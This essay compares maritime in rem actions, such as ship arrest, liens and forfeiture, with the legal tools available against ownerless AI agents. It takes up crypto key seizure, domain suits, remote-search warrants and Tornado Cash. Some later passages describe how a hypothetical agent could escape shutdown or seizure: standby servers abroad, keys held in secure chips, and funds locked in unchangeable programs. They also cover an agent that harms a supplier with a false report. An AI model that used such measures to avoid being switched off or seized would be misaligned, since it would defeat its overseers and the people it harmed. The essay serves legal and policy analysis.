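The firm's right to the ship comes from a maritime lien, a claim attached to the vessel itself. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *The China* (December Term 1868), the lien arises at the moment of the collision and stays with the ship "into whosesoever hands it may come". If the company sold the ship the next morning, the firm could have it arrested even if the buyer had never heard of the collision. The firm could lose the lien by waiting too long to enforce it.

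US federal courts handle these cases under the Supplemental Admiralty Rules. The firm starts by filing a verified complaint, meaning that someone swears to its contents. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Rule C. Actions in rem*, as adopted in 1966, lets a claimant use the procedure to enforce any maritime lien and also sue any person who may be liable, so the firm can proceed against both the ship and the company.

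A judge then reads the complaint. If the conditions for an action in rem appear to exist, the judge authorises a warrant for the ship's arrest, under a 1991 amendment in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Supplemental Rules for Certain Admiralty and Maritime Claims*. Nobody has to warn the owner, who could send the ship to sea with a few hours' notice. A federal court in southern Florida makes this explicit in its local *Rule C. Action in Rem*, which doesn't require anyone to be notified of the judge's review.

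A US marshal, an officer who carries out federal court orders, serves the warrant on the ship and takes custody of it. The claimant pays for this in advance. In Detroit, the deposit covers serving the papers, the marshal's insurance, and ten days of guarding and maintaining the ship, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Actions in Rem and Quasi in Rem*. If the property is intangible, such as freight money that a customer still owes, the court summons whoever controls it.

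The claimant must also notify people with an interest in the ship, and must publish the notice in a newspaper if nobody soon obtains the ship's release. The arrest also serves as notice, since an owner whose ship can't leave port will usually ask why. In *United States v. The Anthony Mangin*, an 1802 forfeiture case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Pennsylvania, Judge Richard Peters explained that "all the world become parties" to a ruling in rem as far as rights in the property are concerned. Anyone with an interest in the property may therefore defend that interest in court. Learned Hand warned that an injunction can't bind the world at large, but a judgment in rem can because it settles only the rights in one piece of property.

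The owner can now appear in court, provide security for the claim and get the ship back while the case continues. When several claims are pending against a ship, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Actions in Rem and Quasi in Rem* sets the bond at double the total claimed or the ship's appraised value, whichever is smaller. A ship worth $5.0 million with $4.3 million of claims against it would need a $5.0 million bond. The ship earns nothing under arrest, so an owner with good insurance will normally pay for its release. An arrest can therefore make a hidden owner come forward without any investigation.

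If nobody appears to defend the ship, the court can enter a default judgment against it and order an auction. Under the U.S. Code's *Court sales to enforce preferred mortgage liens and maritime liens*, the sale ends every existing claim against the ship, and those claims attach to the sale proceeds instead. Without this rule, bidders would offer much less, because a creditor might have the ship arrested again over an old debt.

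### Who gets paid first

Suppose the ship sells for $5.0 million. The survey firm, the unpaid crew and a bank with a mortgage on the ship all have claims.

| Claim, in order of payment | Amount due | Amount paid | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court-approved custody costs | $0.2m | $0.2m | $4.8m |
| Crew wages | $0.3m | $0.3m | $4.5m |
| Collision damage | $4.0m | $4.0m | $0.5m |
| Mortgage | $3.0m | $0.5m | Nothing |

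US law ranks the claims in this order. A properly registered ship mortgage ranks ahead of most other claims but behind court costs and "preferred maritime liens". These include liens for crew wages, salvage and damage from maritime torts, such as a careless collision, under the U.S. Code's *Commercial Instruments and Maritime Liens*. The U.S. Code's *Preferred mortgage liens and enforcement* also lets the bank sue the borrower itself for the unpaid $2.5 million, but the borrower here is a company that no longer owns anything.

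The statute does not rank wages against collision damage, which matters only when there is too little money for both. If the ship sold for only $4.0 million, $3.8 million would remain after costs to pay $4.3 million of wages and collision damage. US courts generally pay the crew first, so the survey firm would receive $3.5 million and the bank nothing.

If a Seattle supplier had also sold the ship $0.4 million of fuel on credit, the supplier would normally be paid before the bank, because a mortgage on a foreign ship ranks behind liens for supplies provided in the United States. That would leave the bank only $0.1 million. If the ship had been American and the bank had filed its mortgage before the fuel was delivered, the supplier would have ranked behind the bank and received nothing.

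The bank had nothing to do with the collision, but it bears most of the loss that the owner can't pay. That gives lenders a good reason to insist that shipowners carry insurance.

### The Malek Adhel and its innocent owners

Most shipowners would be personally liable for a collision their crew caused, even without an action against the ship. What that action adds is clearer in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844), where the ship's owners had done nothing wrong.

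The brig left New York on 30 June 1840 on an ordinary trading voyage to Guaymas, on Mexico's Pacific coast. It carried a cannon, which was usual for such a trip. Over the next seven weeks the captain, Joseph Nunez, chased and fired at other ships on odd pretexts. He made several crews help him set his chronometer, and he asked one for lamp oil although he had enough for a year. One night his men boarded a Portuguese ship and came back with a dog, a jar of sweetmeats and $20, which Nunez had demanded as payment for the shot he had fired at the ship.

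When the brig reached Bahia, in Brazil, the crew refused to keep working until they saw the American consul. A US warship seized the brig, and the government asked a court in Baltimore to forfeit both ship and cargo. The government admitted that the owners had neither planned nor authorised what Nunez did.

The Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of the ship under an 1819 piracy statute, which made no exception for innocent owners. Justice Joseph Story wrote that maritime courts often treat the ship as the offender "from the necessity of the case", because they have no other adequate way to suppress such wrongs or ensure that victims are compensated. The owners got their cargo back because the statute did not mention cargo, and international law generally forfeited cargo only if its owner had taken part in the wrong.

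Losing a ship because of somebody else's crimes is a harsh penalty, but Story reasoned that an owner implicitly accepts the risk of what the captain and crew may do. That is reasonable to expect of people who entrusted Nunez with a ship and a cannon, though less so of a bank that had only lent them money. Congress has since protected lenders. Under the U.S. Code, a forfeiture for breaking US law ends a lender's mortgage on a registered ship only if the lender authorised, consented to or conspired in the breach. This does not protect the bank in the Seattle example, because the survey firm is seeking compensation, not a forfeiture.

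In Story's account, a ship's offence always begins with a human on board. He quoted an earlier opinion in which Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that "inanimate matter can commit no offence" but reasoned that the crew sets a ship in motion and the master guides the crew.

### The compulsory pilot

The owners of the Malek Adhel had put Nunez in charge of their ship, whereas in *The China* the state had imposed the person at fault on the owners.

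On 15 July 1863 the British steamship China, leaving New York for Liverpool, hit and sank the brig Kentucky near the harbour entrance. A licensed local pilot was entirely at fault. New York required foreign ships to take a licensed pilot or pay for one anyway, and the first pilot to offer his services to an arriving ship had the right to bring it in. The China's owners argued that they could not be responsible for a pilot they had been forced to take.

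The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the pilot was compulsory but still held the ship liable. Justice Noah Swayne wrote that this liability came from maritime law and did not depend on the rules about employers and employees. If owners like the Kentucky's could sue only the pilot, he thought, their remedy would often be "a mere delusion", because a pilot could rarely pay for a ship he had sunk. Swayne also noted that the master could still intervene if a pilot was drunk or plainly incompetent.

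A later case involved the same pilotage law, but the claim was against the ship's owner. On 10 December 1892, the French steamship La Bretagne hit a New York pier and did more than $13,000 of damage. A compulsory pilot was again solely to blame. The pier's owner sued the shipping company and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Homer Ramsdell Transportation Company v. La Compagnie Générale Transatlantique* (1901). The company had not chosen the pilot, so it was not liable for his mistakes under common law.

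The pier's owner could not sue the ship instead, because maritime courts did not then hear claims for damage on land. Congress changed that in 1948 with the Admiralty Extension Act, so today the owner of a damaged pier could have the ship arrested.

The compulsory pilot was not the shipowner's employee, just as the heating agent in Truckee was not the software firm's, yet the Kentucky's owners could recover from the China itself. They had to prove bad navigation, but not that the pilot had any legal relationship with the China's owners.

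### Is the ship the wrongdoer or a way to reach its owner?

Lawyers have two theories of the action in rem. Under the personification theory, the ship is the wrongdoer and the real defendant. Under the procedural theory, the owner is the real defendant, and arresting the ship is a way to make the owner come to court and provide security.

*The China* fits the first theory much better, since its owners were probably not personally liable. English courts in the same period held a ship liable only if its owner was liable too, so neither was liable for a compulsory pilot's mistake. Parliament later removed that defence in the Pilotage Act 1913, which made the owner liable.

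The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, expressly chose the procedural theory in *The Indian Grace (No 2)*, decided on 16 October 1997 (Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter, *Republic of India v India Steamship Co Ltd*, 1997) and reported in 1998. The ship had loaded munitions in Sweden for India, and a fire broke out in one of its holds during the voyage. Some of the cargo went overboard, and the Indian government said heat had ruined the rest.

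According to CaseMine's *Republic of India and Others v. India Steamship Company Ltd*, the Indian government first sued the shipping company in India over the missing items and won about £7,200. It also brought an action in rem, against the ship itself, in England for the whole cargo, worth about £2.6 million. A British statute prevents a claimant who has won a foreign judgment from suing the same party again over the same matter. The government argued that the company and the ship were different parties. The House of Lords held that the owner was the defendant in both cases, so the larger claim failed.

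The government had served its English claim on a sister ship, which belonged to the same company but had not carried the munitions. This supports the Lords' view, because it is hard to see how that ship could have been the wrongdoer. But the procedural theory has trouble explaining maritime liens, which a claimant can enforce against a ship even after an innocent buyer has acquired it. The buyer owes the claimant nothing personally, so the arrest can't be enforcing the buyer's own debt.

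The choice of theory matters most when an owner is missing. A case against the ship itself can go ahead without an owner, but if the law treats the owner as the defendant, a claim against a ship that belonged to nobody would have no defendant. English courts would rarely face this problem, because the law usually assigns abandoned property to an owner. When a British company is dissolved, for example, its remaining property normally passes to the Crown.

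Some writers trace the personification theory to the deodand, an old English rule that forfeited to the Crown any property that caused a person's death, such as a cart or a bull. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, made this connection in *The Common Law* (1881). Parliament abolished the rule in 1846, after juries began to order large forfeitures over deaths caused by railway engines.

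The ship's liability resembles the deodand, but it is doubtful that one came from the other. A deodand required a death, and the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that none was due for accidents on the high seas. The proceeds of a deodand also went to the Crown, whereas those of a maritime lien go to the injured party. In *The China*, Swayne instead traced the ship's liability to medieval commerce, when a shipowner could end his own liability by giving up the ship to his creditors.

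### Can a court arrest a craft with no crew?

Crewless vessels already exist. *Contractual and tortious maritime liability regimes and the introduction of autonomous vessels* (Carey, 2023) describes the Mayflower, a research ship that crossed the Atlantic in 2022 with nobody on board. Its software worked out how to avoid other ships without using a computer on shore. Another vessel, the 12-metre Maxlimer, was controlled remotely while it surveyed an underwater volcano in Tonga.

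A claimant who wants to arrest such a craft must first show that it is a ship. Carey's *Can a Remotely-Operated Underwater Vehicle (ROV) Be Arrested?* describes a failed attempt to arrest an underwater vehicle used to inspect and repair pipelines. A larger vessel lowered the vehicle into the water on a tether, and a pilot on that vessel steered it. The Federal Court of Australia held that this particular vehicle was not a ship under the country's Admiralty Act and set aside the arrest warrant. The ruling would be a weak precedent against arresting the Mayflower, because the Mayflower crossed an ocean by itself.

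The general US definition of a vessel covers any craft that can serve as transport on water and doesn't mention a crew. Courts can still misclassify a craft. In *Lozman v. City of Riviera Beach* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a floating home in Florida was not a vessel. By then the city had already had it arrested, bought it at the court's auction and destroyed it. Its owner, Fane Lozman, took the case to the Supreme Court, but an ownerless craft would have nobody to raise the objection.

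The claimant must also prove fault, because arresting a ship does not make it strictly liable for a collision. Carey traces this requirement back many centuries. Under the Rolls of Oléron, a sea code from around 1150, the master and crew of a ship that struck an anchored vessel had to swear on the Gospels that they had not done it deliberately. The two sides then split the loss equally. In 1815 the English judge Lord Stowell set out the later rules. If neither ship was to blame, for example because of a storm, each side bore its own loss. If both were to blame, they shared the loss. If only one was to blame, its side bore the whole loss.

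A crewless ship has nobody to take the oath. Carey also argues that self-learning software makes fault increasingly difficult to determine. She suggests strict liability may be the logical solution, though she expects it to be somewhat difficult to introduce. The maritime lawyer Barış Soyer, whose work she discusses, gives several reasons for strict liability. Dividing fault among the companies behind complex software would be slow and expensive, and the software might do something its designer never intended. Soyer also thinks the public would accept crewless ships more readily if compensation were certain.

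These are good reasons, but ordinary collisions may be easier to judge than Carey and Soyer suggest. International rules specify which ship must give way and require every ship to keep a proper lookout. If a crewless ship holds its course when it should have turned, a court can find that the ship was badly navigated without knowing which line of code caused the error. Fault would be harder to find if the software followed every rule but chose a manoeuvre no sailor would have tried.

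Stones (2017) concludes in *Will the smart ship also be the liable ship?* that international maritime law could not make a crewless ship itself liable. One reason is that corrective measures are difficult to impose on an automated system. Another is that maritime law is built around the owner's liability, and crewless ships will be easier to introduce if the law changes as little as possible.

The first reason matters if the aim is to punish or reform the ship's software, but it matters much less to the survey firm in Seattle, which only wants its $4.0 million and can get it from an auction. Some national law already allows the ship itself to be liable. Under the U.S. Code (2023), "the owner and master of a vessel, and the vessel" can be liable for injuries to passengers. Stones may well be right about international law, but an American court would not need a new treaty to arrest a crewless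 cargo ship after a collision.

### A crewless boat whose owner has died

Suppose the man behind the newsletter had set up a cargo business instead. His agent takes bookings online, sends a small crewless boat between ports on Puget Sound and pays the harbour fees from a digital wallet. The boat keeps sailing after he dies, and a year later it fails to give way to a yacht and does $100,000 of damage.

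The yacht's owner could have the boat arrested the next time it docked. The marshal would have no captain to hand the papers to, but could fix them to the boat and have someone disable the engine so the agent could not sail it away. The yacht's owner would publish a notice, wait, and ask for a default judgment. If the boat sold for $90,000 and the costs came to $20,000, the yacht's owner would receive $70,000. Nobody would need the keys to the wallet, and the buyer would get a boat free of old claims.

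This is a much better result than the supplier could expect from the newsletter agent, but only because the boat is valuable, has to come into port, and can be put under guard by a marshal. If the boat had been worth $15,000, the costs would have used up the whole sale price, and the yacht's owner would have paid to remove a hazard from the water.

The sale would not reach the agent's software either. If the agent runs on a rented server on land, it could lose the boat, keep the money in its wallet and hire another boat. The server is not a ship, so a court could not arrest it under maritime law.

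## What can the authorities seize when the agent is software?

A marshal can arrest a crewless boat because the whole boat is in one place. An AI agent that exists only as software depends on machines, accounts and money that may be in several countries, and US law has a different procedure for seizing each.

| What the agent needs | How US law can take it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle or robot | Police can tow it, and a court can order its sale | It may be worth less than the harm it did |
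| Server | A search warrant, or an order to the host | The agent can rent another |
| Domain name | A lawsuit against the name, or forfeiture | The agent can register another |
| Accounts | A warrant for the contents; the provider can close the account | New accounts are cheap |
| Digital money | Forfeiture, or a court order for a creditor | Somebody has to get the keys |
| Copies of the software | A warrant for each copy that investigators find | One missed copy may be enough to restart the agent |

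Some of these powers, such as searching a server or forfeiting the proceeds of a crime, belong only to the government. A private claimant can sue over a domain name or, after winning a judgment, ask a court to have the debtor's assets sold.

### Civil forfeiture

Civil forfeiture is a government action to take property linked to an offence, without convicting its owner. The property is the defendant, as the brig was in the Malek Adhel case. A federal case usually goes as follows:

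1. **Offence.** Prosecutors identify a crime for which Congress has authorised forfeiture and link the property to it. Depending on the crime, they may have to show that somebody earned the property from it or used the property to commit it.
2. **Seizure.** Agents take the property, normally with a warrant.
3. **Notice.** The government posts a notice on an official website for at least 30 days and writes to anyone it knows may have a claim. Everybody else generally has 60 days from the first posting to come forward.
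4. **Claim.** Anyone who wants the property back must state, under penalty of perjury, what interest they have in it.
5. **Proof.** The government must show that the property is more likely than not subject to forfeiture.
6. **Innocent owners.** A claimant can still keep the property by proving that she didn't know about the crime, or that she did everything she reasonably could to stop it once she knew. Someone who acquired the property after the crime must have paid for it without reason to suspect anything.
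7. **Default.** If nobody files a valid claim, the court can give the property to the government.

If nobody files a claim, a federal agency can complete the forfeiture of most property worth $500,000 or less without going to court. A wallet containing $40,000 could therefore become government property without a judge reviewing the case.

Forfeiture is useful when the suspects are abroad. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney Announces Recovery Of $19.5 Million For Victims* (2026) reports that prosecutors filed two complaints in June 2026 seeking forfeiture of cash and stock from China-based schemes to manipulate share prices. The word "recovery" in the title is slightly premature, because filing a complaint only begins the court case.

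The procedure can also work when there is no owner, because the government can win by default. The difficulty is that somebody must have committed a crime, even though prosecutors don't need a conviction. If the man behind the newsletter agent had built it to defraud subscribers, their payments would be proceeds of his fraud, and the government could take them after his death. But he ran an honest newsletter that later published something false. Nobody lied, for much the same reason that nobody at Anthropic lied to the Philadelphia police, so prosecutors would probably have no grounds to forfeit the wallet.

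The default rule is hard on owners who don't know they own the property. The man's heirs paid nothing for the wallet, so the innocent-owner defence would not protect them if the wallet held the proceeds of fraud. They could still argue that he had committed no fraud, but they are unlikely to see a notice on a government website because they don't know about the wallet.

### How the government gets the keys

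The government can transfer bitcoin only with the wallet's private key, which works like a password. A judgment that it owns the bitcoin isn't enough, so investigators usually try to get the key before they go to court.

In 2016 a hacker stole about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex. Investigators traced much of it to Ilya Lichtenstein, who lived in New York, and got a warrant for his online storage account, where many of the files were encrypted. On 31 January 2022 the investigators decrypted a file that listed about 2,000 wallet addresses with their keys, and used it to move more than 94,000 bitcoin, then worth about $3.6 billion, into government custody. They could do this without breaking the blockchain's security because Lichtenstein had stored his keys in an account they could search with a warrant.

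The government's largest forfeiture case is much less clear on this point. On 14 October 2025 it filed a complaint against about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth around $15 billion. Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice Seizes About $15 Billion in Bitcoin* (2025) calls the bitcoin "the cryptocurrency defendant". Prosecutors allege that the coins came from investment scams run from forced-labour compounds in Cambodia under Chen Zhi, chairman of the conglomerate Prince Group. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*, Chen had personally held the keys. The coins were already in US custody, although he was still at large.

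The announcement didn't explain how they got there. Blockchain analysts have linked the coins to LuBian, a bitcoin-mining business whose wallets somebody emptied in December 2020, apparently because its software had generated guessable keys. A Chinese state cybersecurity agency has accused the US government of being behind that theft. Either way, investigators can't count on every wallet having a weak key.

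The authorities may not need a key if the money is a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. The companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze the tokens at a particular address and issue replacements to them. If an agent keeps its money at an exchange, the exchange holds the keys and can obey a court order.

An agent that pays its own bills has to be able to use its key, so the newsletter agent's key is probably somewhere on the rented server. A court-appointed receiver with access to the machine might therefore find the key, which the man's heirs never had. If the key exists only in the server's temporary memory, the receiver would have to copy it before switching off the machine to take down the false report. Otherwise, the shutdown would destroy the only means of collecting the $40,000.

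A more cautious builder could have stored the key in a secure chip that can approve payments but never reveals the key. The receiver would then have to find a way to make the agent's own software send the money.

### Suing a domain name

In the early years of the web, anyone could register any unused domain name. Fagan recounts that opportunists bought names associated with well-known brands and tried to sell them at high prices. Congress responded in 1999 with the Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act. Because many of the opportunists lived abroad or had registered under false details, the Act lets a trademark owner sue the domain name itself, in an action in rem.

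The claimant must sue in a district where the registrar that sold the name, or the registry that keeps the master list, is located. She must also show either that US courts have no power over the person she would otherwise sue, or that she tried diligently to find that person and failed. A diligent search includes writing to the postal and email addresses the registrant gave and publishing a notice if the court requires it. If she wins, the court can cancel the name or transfer it to her, but it can't award damages against a domain name.

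In *Harrods v. Sixty Internet Domain Names* (2002), the London department store used this procedure against names that an Argentine company had registered, and a federal appeals court upheld the transfer of 54 of them. The court also held that the procedure covers ordinary trademark infringement, which doesn't require bad faith. That would help against an ownerless agent, because there may be no human intent behind the name the software chose.

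This law would do little for the parts supplier. The false report infringes no trademark unless the newsletter's address includes the supplier's brand. Even then, the newsletter could move to a new address for a few dollars a year.

### Warrants to clean computers remotely

An agent might also run on computers it has no right to use. Federal judges normally issue search warrants only for property in their own district, which is a problem when investigators don't know where a computer is or need to search hundreds of them. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has allowed a judge to authorise remote searches outside the district if somebody has used technology to conceal a computer's location, or if a hacking investigation involves damaged computers in five or more districts. Investigators must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, and can do so electronically.

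The FBI used a warrant of this kind in December 2023 against a botnet of hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices. Hackers whom the US government linked to China were using the routers to disguise their traffic. Many of the routers were so old that their manufacturers had stopped issuing security updates. The FBI sent commands that deleted the malicious software and blocked the routers from contacting the botnet's controllers. The routers' owners had done nothing wrong, and most presumably knew nothing about it.

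The repair was also temporary, because restarting a router removed the block and left the device open to infection again. Security researchers later reported that the hackers were rebuilding the network.

If an AI agent spread by breaking into other people's computers, the FBI could seek a warrant to remove it from them. Investigators need only probable cause, and at that stage they would rarely know that no human was behind the intrusions. They could therefore get a warrant even if an ownerless agent can't commit a computer crime, which generally requires intent. An agent that paid for its servers honestly would be harder to reach, because there would be no hacked computers to clean and perhaps no crime to investigate. For servers outside the United States, the FBI would also need help from foreign police.

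### Copies

Once the government has moved cryptocurrency to a new wallet, no copy of the old key can spend it. But when police seize a server, they get the agent's program without taking it away from anyone who has a backup.

The language model is usually a poor target. If the agent rents a commercial model, thousands of other customers use the same one. If it runs an open-weight model, which anybody can download, copies are already on computers all over the world. The newsletter agent is distinctive because of a small set of files containing its instructions, memory, subscriber list and wallet key. Those files are worth seizing, but they are easy to copy because they would fit on a memory stick.

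Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could order the seizure of an agent's operating capital or the "arrest" of its core software. Courts can already do something close to seizing the capital when it is digital money. Arresting the software would be like arresting a ship only if the court knew that it had every copy, because software, unlike a ship, can run in several places at once.

### Van Loon v. Treasury

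All of these procedures assume that somebody can take control of what is being seized. The main case where nobody could involves Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that makes payments hard to trace. As Willett (2024) explains in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a user sends a fixed sum, such as 100 ether, to a pool and receives a password. Anyone with the password can later withdraw the same sum to a different wallet. If thousands of people use the pool, an observer can't easily tell which deposit matches which withdrawal.

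Some Tornado Cash users had good reasons for wanting privacy. One had donated to Ukraine's war effort and was afraid of Russian hackers. But North Korean hackers also used the pools to launder stolen money. In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with it, and six users sued.

The developers could originally change the pool programs, but in 2020 a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants permanently removed anyone's ability to alter, delete or control at least 20 of them. The sanctions statute lets the President block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that these unchangeable programs were not property because they could not be owned. An owner can normally exclude other people, but nobody could stop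 anyone from using these pools.

A lower court had compared the programs to a vending machine, which also deals with customers automatically. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can restock it, unplug it or destroy it. He also noted that the sanctions did not prevent the North Koreans from withdrawing their money. The sanctions therefore mainly affected people who were willing to obey them.

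The court interpreted only the sanctions statutes, not forfeiture law. It expressly left open whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that the Treasury could sanction, and whether such an entity could have an "interest" in the programs. It also distinguished programs that somebody can still change from those that nobody can. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* notes that some legislation requires DAOs to use upgradable programs, which may expose them to sanctions.

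The Treasury chose not to appeal, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025). It removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025, citing "novel legal and policy issues" in a statement quoted in Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. In its *Notice* (2025), the U.S. Department of the Treasury told the trial court that the case was now moot. The judge still ruled in late April that the designation had been unlawful and barred the government from enforcing it, as MLex's *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025) reports. A parallel appeal in the Eleventh Circuit ended that summer without a decision on the question, so no other appeals court ruling conflicts with the Fifth Circuit's.

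The ruling did not protect the people who wrote the programs. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

The government still seizes digital money. CoinLab's *US court forfeits $674K in crypto tied to investment scam* (2026) reports a forfeiture in northern New York on 16 November 2026. A coin in a wallet clearly differs from the Tornado Cash programs, because whoever has the wallet's key can stop everyone else from spending the coin.

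Most ownerless AI agents would also fall outside the ruling, because somebody could own them even though nobody does. The newsletter agent is closer to something that can be owned, since the company that rents out its server can switch the agent off and a person with the key can empty its wallet.

However, the man could have made the $40,000 much harder to seize by putting it into an unchangeable program whose only function was to pay the server host $200 a month. No key would release the balance. A court could order the host to refuse the payments, or it could perhaps collect each $200 as it came out, but recovering the supplier's $40,000 that way would take more than 16 years.

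### Fagan on who should own an abandoned agent

Forfeiture gives property to the state. Fagan instead asks who should own an AI system when nobody can trace its owner. His answer depends on where the system is running and uses two old rules of property law. Under accession, the owner of one thing also owns whatever is closely connected to it, so a farmer who owns a cow owns her calf. Under first possession, an unowned thing, such as a wild elk, belongs to whoever captures it.

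If an untraceable agent runs on a private server that only one firm uses, Fagan would give ownership of it to that firm, much as a beaver that builds its lodge on someone's land generally belongs to the landowner. The agent probably came from inside the firm. If it runs on a large cloud service such as Amazon's, he would give ownership to the first person to get past the agent's encryption and take control of it. Amazon did nothing to attract the agent and has no more reason than anyone else to improve it or sell its services. Decrypted access is also easy to verify.

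Fagan wants the agent to pass quickly to an owner who will put it to good use, pay tax on its income and answer for the harm it does. He suggests that governments or charities pay a bounty where capture would cost more than the agent is worth. He would also offer bounties for malicious agents, such as those that send fraudulent emails. He sees no advantage in making the state the automatic owner, because it would still have to gain control of the agent and, without rivals, would have less reason to hurry.

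Breaking into an agent on somebody else's cloud server is normally a crime. Fagan acknowledges this and suggests changing the law to permit the capture of untraceable AI. That would be risky, because a hacker who broke into an ordinary company's account could claim to have thought it was abandoned. Requiring people to prove their case to a judge and get a licence first would be safer, though slower. Bounties for malicious agents might also tempt people to release agents in order to capture them.

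The incentive to capture an agent is weakest when the agent owes more than it owns. The newsletter agent has caused a loss far larger than its wallet could cover, so nobody sensible would capture it if they then had to pay for that loss. But if the captor were not liable, he could keep the $40,000 and the supplier would get nothing. A better rule would give the captor a fee from the wallet and hold the rest for people the agent had harmed, which is roughly what happens when someone salvages a ship.

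Fagan's approach also can't work on programs like the Tornado Cash pools, because no one can take first possession of a program that can't be controlled, however large the bounty.

### The newsletter's $40,000

Even if the receiver found the key on the server and all the money was still in the wallet, at least $60,000 of the supplier's loss would remain unpaid, and the receiver and the lawyers would also expect their fees.

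The supplier could do worse if prosecutors found that the dead man had defrauded his subscribers and forfeited the wallet first. After a ship's arrest, the court ranks the creditors and pays them from the sale. But in a civil forfeiture, the government's title generally dates back to the crime, so a supplier with a later judgment would have no better claim to the money. It could ask the Justice Department for a share, but the department has discretion to refuse, and its rules are mainly for people who lost money directly to the crime. The cheated subscribers would fit that description much better than the supplier, whose customers had cancelled their orders.

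Taking the money might not stop the newsletter either. The agent doesn't copy itself, but before he died the man could have set up a standby server in another country, as many people do for a website they depend on. If the main server stopped responding, the standby would start up and restore the archive, including the false report. The supplier would have to start over in a foreign court, and by then the wallet might hold only a few hundred dollars.

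## Should an AI agent be made answerable in its own right?

The supplier in the newsletter case has to pursue the server, the wallet and the dead man's estate separately because there is no single defendant to sue. A legislature could create one by letting claimants sue the agent itself. Leibo and colleagues, researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, propose this for agents whose owners are dead or can't be found.

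### Personhood in parts

Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, whereas lawyers usually divide the world into persons and things. They take the idea from Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom's research on property, which showed that someone can have the right to use land without the right to sell it. A company can already own a factory and be sued over its smoke, but it can't vote. An agent might have a duty to pay for the damage it does and few other duties or rights, which Leibo and colleagues call "sanctionability without suffrage".

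A court would not have to decide whether the agent is conscious. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without declaring that it has a mind. The river's personhood consists mostly of duties that other people owe to it, whereas an ownerless agent's would consist mostly of duties that it owes to others.

The agent would also need an address, meaning a stable name under which people could identify it, notify it and impose consequences on it. A court could then rule against a named defendant and seize its money and software.

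Researchers who favour the idea sometimes also propose letting agents bring lawsuits themselves. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) quotes a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh under which agents "could sue and be sued in their own 'name' in court". Letting agents sue is separate from letting others sue them, and only the latter would help the parts supplier.

### Why a human sponsor may be missing

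Requiring every agent to have a human or a company that answers for it would be simpler, but Leibo and colleagues reject this as insufficient. An owner can die while the agent keeps running, or can hide behind anonymous shell companies. A guardian, who would manage the agent's affairs much as a board manages a company's, can disappear too. Even an owner who is easy to find may argue that she neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did.

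They expect such cases to be common, although nobody has yet documented an ownerless agent causing serious harm. They also suggest that some of these agents may be worth keeping. For example, people might trust an agent to settle a certain kind of dispute, and it might go on doing so for years after its owner dies. Another might direct payments or run part of a supply chain, so that switching it off would hurt everyone who depends on it, as the failure of a large bank would.

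That is a good reason to want something better than shutting the agent down, but a weaker reason to make it a legal person. When a large bank fails, the authorities put somebody in charge of it, and a court could likewise appoint a human administrator for the payments agent. The administrator would need access to the agent's keys, which legal personhood wouldn't provide.

### How far is an agent like a ship?

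Leibo and colleagues call the parallel with ships "striking", and it is in one respect, since the owners of both can be distant or hidden. But a court can arrest and sell a ship only because of physical and commercial facts, most of which do not apply to software.

| What makes ship arrest work | Does an AI agent share it? | What the law would have to create |
|---|---|---|
| The ship is one object in one place | No, copies can run in several countries at once | A way to tie the agent to one account or key |
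| It has to come into port | Partly, since it needs a server and a way to pay | Duties on hosts and payment firms |
| It is worth money at auction | Seldom, apart from its wallet | A compulsory fund or insurance |
| Its owner loses money while it is under arrest | Only if there is an owner and the agent is profitable | Nothing can replace a missing owner |
| A buyer gets it free of old claims | No rule says so | A statute on the sale of agents |

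An agent can run in several places at once, which complicates jurisdiction as well as seizure. A Seattle court has power over a cargo ship because the ship is in Seattle. If an agent is running in Virginia and Singapore at the same time, courts in both places could claim to have arrested it, and neither could be sure that it had stopped.

The newsletter agent shows why an agent may sell for little. Its language model belongs to somebody else and its code may be free, so a buyer would be paying for the subscriber list and the newsletter's reputation, which the false report has just damaged. The seller also couldn't promise that no copy remained, and a buyer wouldn't pay much if a copy might start serving the same subscribers the next day.

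An owner's reason to appear in court depends on how much it would cost to replace what was seized. The owner of a $5.0 million ship will normally post a bond to get it back. MJ Rathbun's operator was using free software on a virtual machine and could have started another agent the same afternoon, so arresting the agent would have given the operator almost no reason to appear.

The analogy therefore supports letting claimants proceed without an owner, but it provides few of the legal mechanisms for doing so. Value is the easiest of the missing features to create by law.

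### A fund for each agent

Roman slaveowners often gave a slave a *peculium*, a separate fund to do business with. People who traded with the slave could claim against the owner, but generally only up to the value of the fund. Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium", under which an agent would need registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might do.

Suppose the law requires $50,000 for any agent that runs crop-spraying drones. One agent misreads a field boundary and sprays weedkiller on two neighbouring farms. A vineyard loses $180,000 and a vegetable grower loses $20,000. If they share the fund in proportion to their losses, each recovers 25%:

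- The vineyard receives $45,000 and is still short by $135,000.
- The vegetable grower receives $5,000 and is still short by $15,000.

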